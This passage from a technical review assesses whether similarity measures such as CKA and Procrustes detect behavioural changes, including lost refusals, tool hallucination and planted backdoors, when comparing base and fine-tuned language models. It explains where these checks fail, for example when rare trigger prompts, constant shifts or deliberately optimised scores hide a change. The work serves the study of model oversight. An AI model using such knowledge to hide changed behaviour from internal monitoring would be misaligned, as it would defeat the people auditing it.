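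The layer mattered at least as much as the measure. CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy peaked at 0.658 in layer 7, slightly above both Procrustes and PWCCA. In layer 12 it fell to 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes, 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.609 for the plain mean CCA correlation. Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to test whether the gaps could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA's lead over Procrustes and Procrustes's lead over CKA were both statistically significant. In earlier layers, these differences were sometimes not significant.

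No measure did well in the last three rows, which cover 100 smaller BERTs, one for each combination of ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds. At most layers, the correlations with accuracy on the Numerical stress test were not significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. Someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would have less reason to worry about the second explanation, since the two models share their pretraining, but more reason to worry about the first, because the behavioural shift may well be small.

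The measures did no better on image classifiers. The correlations were close to zero when averaged over 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise. For changes in contrast, they were negative, at −0.225 for Procrustes and −0.145 for CKA. The researchers could not compute PWCCA for these networks because there were fewer images than units.

### When a few inputs dominate the score

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari and colleagues prove how far. Divide the inputs into a group S and the rest, and move one of the two groups a distance *c* in any fixed direction. (After centring, it makes no difference which group moves.) As *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original activations and the altered ones approaches

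$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, x̄_S is their mean activation after centring, and the λ_i are the variances of the components. The participation ratio D estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It is 1 if one component has all the variance and equals the number of components if all have equal variance.

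For the invented 21-component layer, D is 3.7. If S is a single prompt out of 500, at a typical distance from the average, the limit is 1/499 × 1 × 1.94, or about 0.004. Changing the activations for one prompt can therefore lower CKA from 1 to almost 0, even with the other 499 unchanged.

According to the formulas for a prompt moving in a new direction, CKA falls to 0.5 only when the prompt has moved about 21 times the typical distance from the average. Normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the Procrustes angle, reaches 0.5 at about 39 times that distance and eventually drops to 0.045. Procrustes distance is thus more robust to a single outlier than CKA is, but an outlier can still distort it.

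Davari and colleagues tested the effect on a small image classifier, using its last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 pictures in ten classes. They moved one class's activations away from the rest without crossing any of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier sorted more than 90 per cent of the pictures correctly both before and after the move. Moving one picture's activations instead of a whole class's had the same effect, but only at much larger distances.

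The RBF version of CKA offers little protection against shifts in part of the data. In a test on two artificial clouds of points, both RBF and linear CKA fell below 0.2 when one cloud moved away from the other. RBF CKA was unaffected only with the smallest bandwidth, 0.2 times the median distance, where it is much less informative.

CKA is equally low whether or not such a move affects what the network computes. The move has no effect if the next layer's weights are all perpendicular to the direction of movement, but otherwise it may alter the model's behaviour.

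#### Setting CKA to a chosen value

The same paper shows that CKA scores can be changed almost at will. Davari and colleagues took a trained image classifier and computed its CKA map, a grid of scores between every pair of its layers. They then trained the network further to make this map match a target while keeping the network's outputs close to the original ones. The balance between these two goals shifted automatically whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far.

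The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. Versions trained to have high or low CKA between all their layers reached 85.5 and 85.4 per cent respectively. With the RBF kernel, the low-CKA version was slightly less accurate, at 84.3 per cent. Other targets were drawings, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and the networks that reproduced them were 85.3 to 85.7 per cent accurate. In the version with high CKA between all layers, the researchers found that training had pushed part of one class far away from the rest. Their theorem describes this mechanism, but the training objective did not specify it.

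This is strong evidence that CKA and accuracy need not change together, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning for two reasons. The maps compare layers within one network, not two versions of a model, and the changes came from deliberate optimisation. Davari and colleagues note that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications. They urge most caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with models downloaded from the internet.

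They also found fairly high CKA between the early layers of three classifiers, where they had expected low scores. One network had learned the real labels, one had memorised random labels and one had not been trained. Their filters, the small patterns that the first layers respond to, looked drastically different. Together with the deletion experiments on BERT, these results show that CKA can stay high when a network loses useful information and fall when the representations of a few inputs move harmlessly.

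*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of similarities, so a distant outlier counts no more than a modest one. Its tests perturb 2 per cent of the points, in artificial data and in 10,000 activations from an image model. The paper argues that a reliable measure should stay close to 1 because the other 98 per cent are identical. That is sensible if the perturbed points are noise. But if only rare prompts trigger a behaviour, those prompts may be the only ones that matter for detecting it, and a measure designed to discount them would be a poor choice.

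### Broader comparisons

Two later studies covered more measures. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image models on 20 sets of pictures, using eight similarity measures and nine measures of behaviour. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations and used the readout's decisions on new pictures as the model's behaviour. They then checked whether pairs of models with similar activations also made similar decisions.

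The average correlation with behaviour was 0.70 for Procrustes and 0.66 for linear CKA, but only 0.22 for CCA. Procrustes also separated trained from untrained networks most clearly, with a gap between the two groups' scores of 3.73 times their spread, compared with 0.57 for CCA. The average correlation among the measures of behaviour was 0.85, compared with 0.58 among the similarity measures.

These results support Ding and colleagues' case for Procrustes, but the differences between models were coarse. Some of the networks were untrained, and much of a measure's correlation can come from separating those from the trained ones. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore subtler variations. Their method also trains a new readout for every model, so the readout adapts to any rotation of the activations. The later layers of a fine-tuned language model may not adapt in this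 way.

#### ReSi and a small language model

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks 24 measures with six tests across text, images and graphs. Two of the tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions, much as Ding and colleagues' benchmarks do. The other four create groups of representations that ought to differ. Three do this by training models on randomised labels, on data with misleading shortcuts or on distorted data. The fourth checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

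Linear CKA ranked first for language across all the tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half. The benchmark's general recommendation for language models is CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that compares tables of distances between inputs.

This ranking is compatible with the BERT results, in which CKA missed the loss of most components, because the tests measure different things. None of the six tests here removes low-variance components while leaving the high-variance ones alone, and several involve drastic changes, such as training on random labels. CKA's emphasis on high-variance components does little harm when those components change. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that CKA would detect a small behavioural shift.

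The benchmark includes one generative language model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Its fine-tuned versions all start from the same pretrained weights, so it is the closest match to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The table covers two of the tests on two datasets, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (the film reviews). All scores use the last hidden layer at the final token of the prompt.

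| Test on SmolLM2 | CKA | Procrustes, normalised | Procrustes, unnormalised | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs, MNLI | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Difference in outputs, SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 | failed |
| Shortcuts, MNLI | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Shortcuts, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.88 | failed |

The first two rows show rank correlations between similarity scores and differences in output probabilities, for fine-tuned models that differ only in their seed. On MNLI, CKA and SVCCA are almost uninformative, while unnormalised Procrustes does well. On SST-2 the order reverses, so a researcher who used only one dataset would trust different measures depending on which one they used. Each row covers only ten models, or 45 pairs, so some of this may be chance.

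Normalisation alone changes the result. On MNLI, scaling each matrix to unit size lowers the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.60 to 0.39, evidently because the overall size of the activations carried information about the outputs. Klabunde and colleagues found a larger gap for BERT models trained on random labels for the film reviews, where the unnormalised version scored 0.86 and the normalised one 0.49.

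### The nearest thing to a planted behaviour

The lower two rows of the table come from a test in which Klabunde and colleagues inserted an answer into each training prompt as a hint and varied how often the hint was right. In one group of five models, the hint was right on every training example. In a second group, it was right on 84 per cent of them for MNLI and 89 per cent for SST-2, and in a third it was no more reliable than always guessing the most common answer. Models in the first two groups learned to rely on the hint, to different degrees. The researchers then gave all the models the same test prompts with random hints and checked whether similarity scores were higher within groups than between them.

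A perfect separation scores 1, and random similarity values would score about 0.29. On MNLI, Procrustes separated the groups perfectly and CKA nearly did. On SST-2, CKA and SVCCA were clearly better than Procrustes. The best measure therefore depended on the dataset, even with a known behavioural difference.

The design makes detection easier because every test prompt contained a hint that could trigger the habit. A fine-tuned model's new behaviour might appear on only a few prompts, or on none of those a researcher chooses. The test also compares fine-tuned models with one another, not with the model they came from, and uses only the last hidden layer, where a difference in the answer is likely to be most visible.

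It also controls the habit but not how SmolLM2 represents that habit. Nobody knows how many directions the hint occupied in the model, or how much of the variance they held, so the scores cannot be compared with the predictions for a single small component. None of the studies described here inserts a direction of known size into a language model, confirms that it changes behaviour and then tests several measures on the result. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed a similar check for tools meant to explain a model's predictions, using models with deliberate backdoors that make them misclassify certain inputs. For similarity measures, such a test would need to vary the strength of the planted direction and the share of prompts that activate it, because CKA and Procrustes should, according to their formulas, respond differently to both.

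## Choosing the prompts, the token positions and the noise floor

In the SmolLM2 test, every prompt contained a hint that could trigger the learned habit. Someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version has to find such prompts first, then choose which tokens to read and estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. A mistake in any of these steps can hide a real change or suggest one that isn't there.

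### Prompts that call on the behaviour

A general sample of web pages or encyclopedia articles contains few requests that a model would refuse. If fine-tuning affects only such requests, nearly all rows are the same in X and Y, so CKA hardly changes, as in the invented 21-component layer. More text of the same kind doesn't help. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a larger sample reduces random error, but a skewed sample still converges to the score for a differently weighted population.

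A better approach uses two sets of prompts that match in length, topic, language and phrasing, with only one set designed to elicit the behaviour. For refusal, a request for help picking a neighbour's lock could go with a request for help fitting a lock. For self-reports, "Do you get bored?" could go with "Do teenagers get bored?"

Scoring each set separately shows on which prompts the activations changed more, but it can miss a shift of one set relative to the other. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations for every harmful prompt and leaves those for the harmless prompts alone. Centring removes this constant shift within the harmful set, so CKA is 1 for that set, as it is for the unchanged harmless set. Only a score computed on the two sets together can detect the change.

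### Refusals lost to harmless reasoning data

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, scored harmful and harmless prompts separately. They used LoRA to fine-tune the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 harmless worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning. They then gave the models the 300 harmful prompts of the HEx-PHI benchmark and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. The 3B model fulfilled 20.3 per cent of these prompts, up from 10.0 per cent before fine-tuning, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent. Scores on graduate-level science questions stayed within three points of the base models'.

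To find the layers responsible, they computed linear CKA between the base and fine-tuned models on the harmful prompts and on 300 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then took the ratio of the two CKA distances:

$$r=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the activations changed more on harmful prompts. The table shows selected layers of the 3B model, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. The last column shows the average movement along a safety direction, a second measurement discussed later.

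| Layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 | −0.76 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 | −1.27 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 0.957 | 1.88 | +0.23 |
| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 | +0.28 |
| 26 | 0.775 | 0.844 | 1.45 | +0.40 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 | −16.42 |

The activations changed most in the last layer, but almost equally on both sets. CKA alone would identify that layer, while the ratio is highest in layers 20 to 26, with a peak of 2.27 at layer 23. In the 7B model, the ratio peaks at 1.50 in layer 17 and falls to 0.70 in layer 24.

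Ratios of small numbers are unstable, however. The ratio at layer 6 is 2.21, nearly as high as the peak, but the two CKA distances behind it are only 0.024 and 0.011. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise, which is plausible, but they did not measure the noise. Their two sets differ in topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness, so the ratio may partly reflect topic and phrasing.

#### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

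Zhu and colleagues also trained two linear probes at every layer. One classified prompts as harmful or harmless, with an accuracy of 98 per cent or slightly higher in both models, before and after fine-tuning. The other used only harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse. Before fine-tuning, this second probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome in the layers with the highest ratios, but afterwards it did no better at any layer. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

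The first result is solid, but the second is weaker than it sounds. The 3B base model fulfilled only about 26 of the 300 prompts, so a probe that always predicts refusal would be right about 91 per cent of the time. The trained probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 92.3 per cent against 91.7. The fine-tuned model still refused about 80 per cent of the harmful prompts, so it had not completely stopped acting on a prompt's harmfulness.

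#### Displacement along a safety direction

The second measurement subtracts one model's activations from the other's and projects the difference onto a fixed direction:

$$d_\ell=\left(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_\ell^{\text{base}}\right)\cdot \hat S_\ell.$$

Here the *h* terms are the two models' activations at layer ℓ for the same prompt, and Ŝ is the safety direction, a unit vector. A positive value means movement towards refusal, and a negative value means movement towards compliance. Unlike CKA, this measure preserves a shift that is the same for every prompt.

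To find Ŝ, Zhu and colleagues paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant answer, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets in the base model. Every refusal had the same wording, which keeps style constant but may tie the direction to that wording. They read these activations at the end of the answer but measured displacement before any answer began.

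In layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, displacement was negative throughout and averaged −7.08. In layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, it ranged from −1.00 to +0.69 and averaged −0.013. At layer 23, where the CKA ratio peaks, the average movement was slightly towards refusal. A high ratio therefore does not indicate which way the activations moved, or whether they moved along the safety direction.

Displacement also varied between prompts. Among the roughly 100 prompts per model whose harmfulness score changed, displacement correlated with the change in score at 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that prompts which moved further from refusal got more harmful answers. But positive displacement means movement towards refusal, so a positive correlation supports their interpretation only if they counted an increase in harm as a negative change. They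 do not say which score they subtracted from which.

They trace the displacement to a conflict between the safety direction and a reasoning direction, which separates correct from incorrect solutions. After they corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, with an average size of about 0.13. But the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones came from the model, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect whether the model wrote the text.

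The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on squared displacement in the layers they had selected using the ratio. In the 7B model, the penalty cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 11.3 per cent, below the base model's share. In the 3B model, the share fell only to 18.7 per cent, and they had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32 to bring it back to 10.0 per cent. The CKA peak therefore covered enough of the relevant layers in the 7B model but not in the 3B model.

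#### Where the effect did not appear

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern, a loss of safety with reasoning intact, in four other settings and found it in none.

| Setting | Harmful requests fulfilled, before and after | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, other maths data (MetaMathQA) | 10.0%, 12.7% | lower |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7%, 5.0% | lower on competition maths |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0%, 30.7% | much lower |
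| Qwen2.5-14B, two runs | 7.0%, then 6.3% and 4.7% | mixed |

They report no CKA ratios for these settings. A peak above 2 might also appear in models that keep refusing, and then it would not indicate lost safety. Computing the ratio for the 14B model would be an easy and useful control.

### Which tokens to read

Zhu and colleagues took their readings at the last token before the answer, where the model's next word begins either a refusal or a compliant reply. This is usually a sensible position for studying refusal, but fine-tuning made it less suitable here, because the 3B model then opened 46 per cent of its responses to harmful prompts with a written-out thinking passage, and the 7B model 60 per cent. About 40 per cent of the responses with such a passage were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of the others.

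The second probe may therefore have failed because the decision moved into the thinking passage, which comes after the token that the probe reads. To check, a researcher could record one thinking passage, feed it to both models and read the token where it ends. Both models have to process the same text, or the rows no longer match.

The main alternative is mean-pooling, which averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt. It suits properties of the whole text, such as its topic, but dilutes a change at a single position. If fine-tuning changes only the last of 50 tokens, the pooled vector moves a fiftieth as far, and the variance of the change shrinks by a factor of 2,500. Zhu and colleagues promise mean-pooled results in one appendix, but their paper only compares two versions of the last-token position.

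Mean-pooling can also let a single token dominate the average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 1.000 between the pooled activations of almost any two words, even random pairs. An enormous activation at an early token caused this, and excluding the first position fixed it.

Centring does not fully solve this, because prompts differ in length. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the first token of every prompt had an activation of 8,000, it would contribute 400 to an average over 20 tokens but only 200 over 40. The largest component of the pooled matrix would then mostly track prompt length, which is the same for both models, and CKA would be close to 1 for that reason alone.

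Reading the last token avoids this if every prompt ends the same way. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme activations on opening tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. If only some prompts end in a full stop, a few rows of the matrix may be far larger than the rest. A chat template prevents this by adding the same closing tokens to every prompt.

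### Outliers that remain

Leaving out a token removes only one kind of outlier. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes large values that occur at very few tokens from outlier features, which are units with large activations across many tokens. In the Llama 2 models it examined, no unit had both. Outlier features therefore remain whichever token the researcher reads, and they affect CKA if their values vary between prompts.

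Models differ greatly in how concentrated their variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that one or two components hold 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, while models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds. If one component holds 90 per cent, the formula for scrambled components gives a CKA of at least 0.98 even when noise has replaced everything else. A score of 0.98 is therefore much weaker evidence of similarity in such a layer than in one where the variance is evenly spread.

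A few inputs can have the same effect as a few units. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied image classifiers in which long runs of layers had very high CKA with one another. The cause was a small group of images with similar backgrounds and very large activations. When they left out the 10 per cent of images with the largest values on the first component, the pattern disappeared in all three networks they checked, and in one of them leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

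The same check works for prompts. A researcher can rank them by their value on the first principal component, recompute the score without the top few and report both scores. The researcher should also examine the excluded prompts, since they may be the ones on which the behaviour changed.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends a different remedy, standardising the units so that all have equal variance. It found that one to five units drove most of the variation in similarity between words in the language models of the time, although the models' behaviour did not depend mainly on these units. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, standardising each model separately would hide any change in the scale of a unit. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations keeps such changes visible.

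### How many prompts

Carefully matched prompts are scarce, and small samples make models look more alike than they are. Zhu and colleagues used 300 prompts per set for layers of 2,048 and 3,584 units, and the standard CKA formula without debiasing. For random numbers in matrices of those shapes, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives CKAs of 0.87 and 0.92. The inflation is smaller for real activations, since the 3B model scored 0.459 in the last layer. But it depends on how evenly variance is spread, so it may differ between harmful and harmless prompts and distort their ratio.

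Debiased CKA largely removes this problem. It can also be computed in batches when there are too many prompts to process together. Nguyen and colleagues average the unbiased HSIC estimates over batches before dividing to get CKA, and the result converges to the same value whatever the batch size.

Saving memory by dropping units is riskier. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that sampling units lowers debiased CKA. According to their approximation, two identical representations with about 200 effective dimensions would score only 0.5 if a researcher independently sampled 200 units from each. Every unit in a language model is available, so researchers don't need to take this risk.

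Procrustes and other shape distances are harder to correct. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) explains that with many units and few inputs, the best rotation overfits by aligning chance patterns in the sample, which makes the measured distance too small. Two matrices of unrelated random numbers with 500 prompts and 4,096 units would have a normalised Bures similarity of about 0.97, higher than their uncorrected CKA of 0.89.

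The error also shrinks slowly as prompts are added. Under Pospisil and colleagues' bounds, halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and keeping it constant when the number of units doubles takes two to four times as many. Their worst-case example implies that, with 4,096 independent units of equal variance, it would take about 295,000 prompts to bring the similarity of unrelated activations down to 0.1. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version should take fewer, because language model activations vary along far fewer effective dimensions and the bias is worst for representations that are far apart. Pospisil and colleagues also offer an estimator with much less bias but more random variation.

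### Measuring the noise floor

Even an unbiased score varies with the prompts and with the training run. Three controls cover different sources of error.

#### Split halves

The first control measures how much the score depends on the particular prompts.

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, keeping matched pairs together.
2. Compute the score between the base and fine-tuned models on each half, and record the difference between the two scores.
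3. Repeat with many random splits. Half of the typical difference is a rough standard error for the score on the full set.

A ratio like Zhu and colleagues' should be computed separately on each half of the prompts to show whether the 2.21 at layer 6 is stable. The scores should be debiased, because halving the number of prompts increases the bias.

A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws prompts with replacement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models at the last input token, uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples to put intervals around its average CKA. The drawback for CKA is that a resample contains some prompts twice, and a prompt and its duplicate are perfectly similar in both models. Debiasing removes the diagonal entries, which compare each prompt with itself, but it keeps the entries that compare duplicates because it treats them as different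 prompts.

#### Shuffled rows

The second control shows what score unrelated activations would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this control into a general procedure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

1. Compute the observed score *s* between X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that they no longer belong to the same prompts as the rows of X, and compute the score again. Do this K times.
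3. Pool the observed score with the K shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as a threshold.
4. Set the calibrated score to 0 if *s* is below the threshold, and otherwise rescale it so that the maximum is still 1.
5. Calculate the p-value as

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Uncorrected CKA was just as high after shuffling as before, while debiased CKA was about 0 in both cases.

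A base model and its fine-tuned version will nearly always pass this test because they are closely related. The control is still useful because it shows how much of the scale from 0 to 1 is usable. If shuffled activations already score 0.9, a real score of 0.97 is much weaker evidence of similarity.

Gröger and colleagues also warn against picking the best of many layers, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. The same problem applies to picking the layer that changed most, so anyone who reports the largest ratio among 36 layers should also take the largest ratio from each control.

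#### A second training seed

Neither of these controls shows how repeating the training would change the results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this by changing only the random seed, which set LoRA's starting weights and the order of the data. Benchmark scores varied between runs by about twice the 3.4 percentage points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

Zhu and colleagues used only one training seed. With penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, their 3B model fulfilled 7.7, 10.3, 18.0 and 10.0 per cent of harmful requests respectively. The jump to 18.0 has no obvious explanation, and differences between individual runs may be nearly as large as the effect under study.

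Internal similarity also varies between seeds. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, apply this control layer by layer. They continued training a French text encoder on biomedical text in two ways. One version learned to fill in masked words throughout, while the other spent most of its training predicting the next word before returning to masked words. The average CKA distance between the two was 56.5 per cent. Two versions trained only on masked words with different seeds were already 49.7 per cent apart.

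Subtracting the seed noise would leave only 6.8 points, but the average hides large differences between layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie therefore divide by the noise at each layer:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\text{CKA distance between the two training methods at layer }\ell}{\text{CKA distance between two seeds of one method at layer }\ell}.$$

This ratio was between 5 and 44 in the first eight layers and close to 1 in the middle and deep layers. The deep layers had changed a lot, but two seeds of the same method differed there by about as much.

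An intervention supports this reading. Freezing the first eight layers during next-word training lowered the average score on eight biomedical tasks from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of the version trained only on masked words. Freezing layers 8 to 14 left it at 61.2.

Their noise estimate comes from a single pair of seeds, and both runs saw the data in the same order, so it leaves out variation due to data order. Dividing by this estimate also exaggerates differences in layers where the noise is close to zero, so it is safer to report the two distances alongside their ratio.

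For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the equivalent control is a second fine-tuned copy with a new seed. Suppose both copies are equally far from the base model and the changes are small. If the two sets of changes have nothing in common, the Procrustes distance between the copies will be about 1.4 times either copy's distance from the base model, as in a right-angled triangle. A much shorter distance means most of the change is reproducible. To link the change to a particular behaviour, the researcher also needs a copy trained in the same way on data that leaves the behaviour unchanged.

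## Reading a near-perfect score between a base and a post-trained model

Even if a similarity score passes every check on prompts, tokens and noise, it can still reveal little about behaviour. The best-documented example comes from *PRISM*, which found a CKA of about 1.0 between models before and after reinforcement learning. Other studies suggest what such a score can miss and where to look for it.

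### A CKA above 0.998 after reinforcement learning

*PRISM* trains its models in two stages. The first, mid-training, continues next-token prediction on about 27 billion tokens rich in maths, code and science. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers. The near-perfect scores compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the base model here is the mid-trained one.

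For three models, the researchers took 200 texts each from Wikipedia, general web pages and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens in a text and computed linear CKA. The table gives the lowest CKA score across layers and the share of 200 competition maths problems that each model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Wikipedia | Web pages | GSM8K | Problems solved |
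|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5%, then 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1%, then 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6%, then 83.0% |

*PRISM* concludes that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry that mid-training created and makes its gains within it. That is a fair description of how these texts relate to one another. Having few prompts does not explain the near-perfect score after reinforcement learning either. With 200 prompts and 4,096 units, uncorrected CKA would be about 0.95 even for unrelated random numbers, but it could still have fallen, because the same method gave much lower scores when it compared the original models with the mid-trained ones. On GSM8K, those scores were 0.63 at Granite's last layer and 0.41 at layer 48 of Nemotron-H.

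The conclusion goes too far if "geometry" means everything that behaviour depends on. In the invented 21-component layer, replacing the whole refusal signal with noise gave a CKA of 0.9996, the same as Llama's lowest score in the table. Averaging over tokens hides more, because it dilutes any change confined to a few positions.

The benchmark gains were also measured on answers that the models wrote, whereas CKA compared activations on fixed texts. The longer a written answer is, the more likely a small change in the model is to alter it. If reinforcement learning changed a model's choice at one token in 500, a 1,000-token answer would have an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one changed token, and everything after that token could differ.

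Some of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers. Answers to the problems in the table were limited to 7,680 tokens, and reinforcement learning penalised repetition and missing stop tokens. In *PRISM*'s main evaluation, which allowed 32,000 tokens, Llama improved only from about 73.5 per cent to between 77 and 79 on the same benchmark. The two evaluations also differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. Other gains were large even with the longer limit, such as Granite's rise from 29.1 to 52.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

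The weights also changed little. Reinforcement learning moved only about 5 per cent of them by more than 1 per cent, and the total change was 370 to 580 times smaller than in mid-training. But the size of a change does not determine its effect. When the researchers skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Granite model, the weights changed by nearly the same amount as they did with mid-training first, yet accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, stayed near zero. *PRISM* does not report CKA for that version. If it is also close to 1, which seems likely given how little the weights changed, then CKA is near 1 after both successful and failed training.

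*RL's Razor* (2025) found that models can reach similar accuracy on a new task but have very different similarity scores against the base model. It compared models trained by supervised fine-tuning with models trained by reinforcement learning, using a nearest-neighbour variant of CKA. The reinforcement-learning models scored 0.94 against the base model, while the supervised ones diverged substantially. The paper links the lower scores to the forgetting of older abilities.

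### Lower scores on requests for missing tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found much lower CKA after reinforcement learning. It studied tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one. Its benchmark covers 296 tools, each with one request made when no tools are available and another made when the only available tool is unsuitable.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, which involves no tools, its hallucination on both kinds of tool request still rose as its maths improved. CKA between the trained model and the base model stayed above 0.9 at every layer on maths problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on the tool requests.

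After a separate model was trained on synthetic tool-use tasks, its hallucination rate with no tools available rose from 34.8 to 90.2 per cent. Yin and colleagues report that this model's CKA falls smoothly with depth. In a further analysis of the same model, CKA drops sharply to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers, which doesn't quite match the smooth fall. The scores for maths and tool inputs were close together in that analysis, so the stability on maths problems after GSM8K training is not a general feature of reinforcement learning.

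The difference from *PRISM* is partly due to inputs, because *PRISM* tested no tool requests. Both studies found high scores on maths problems, although "above 0.9" allows a far larger change than 0.9997. Training probably explains some of the remaining difference. *PRISM*'s models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning during mid-training, whereas Yin and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model and trained it on one narrow dataset. Token choice may also matter, but Yin and colleagues do not state which tokens their CKA scores use. Running their tool requests through *PRISM*'s models would separate the effects of inputs and training.

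The low score on tool requests may also reflect how similar the requests are. Half of the benchmark's requests name the tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", so their activations may vary less than those for maths problems. In Usama and Chang's bound, the loss in CKA depends on the size of the change relative to the spread of the activations across prompts. If the spread is half as large, the same change can lower CKA by four times as much. Reporting the average size of the change on each set of prompts would show whether the model changed more on tool requests.

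Finding the layer with the lowest CKA also does not show where in the model the behaviour arises. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones. The classifiers worked best on the residual stream from layer 20 onwards, with accuracies above 64 per cent, but CKA had dropped most in earlier layers.

Another of their experiments could serve as a control. They trained the same chat model on the same tool data without letting it reason first, and its hallucination rate with no tools available rose only to 41.4 per cent. They report no CKA for this version. If its CKA fell as far as it did for the version that reasoned, CKA would be tracking the tool training rather than the hallucination.

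### How much a constant shift can do

*PRISM*'s scores would be the same if reinforcement learning had added one fixed vector to the activations for every text, because centring removes such a vector. Sinii and colleagues trained only one added vector per layer, and their results show how large a change in behaviour could occur without affecting these scores. The table extends the earlier example to all four of their models, giving accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, after training on GSM8K.

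| Model | Before training | Vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 86.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 76.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 |

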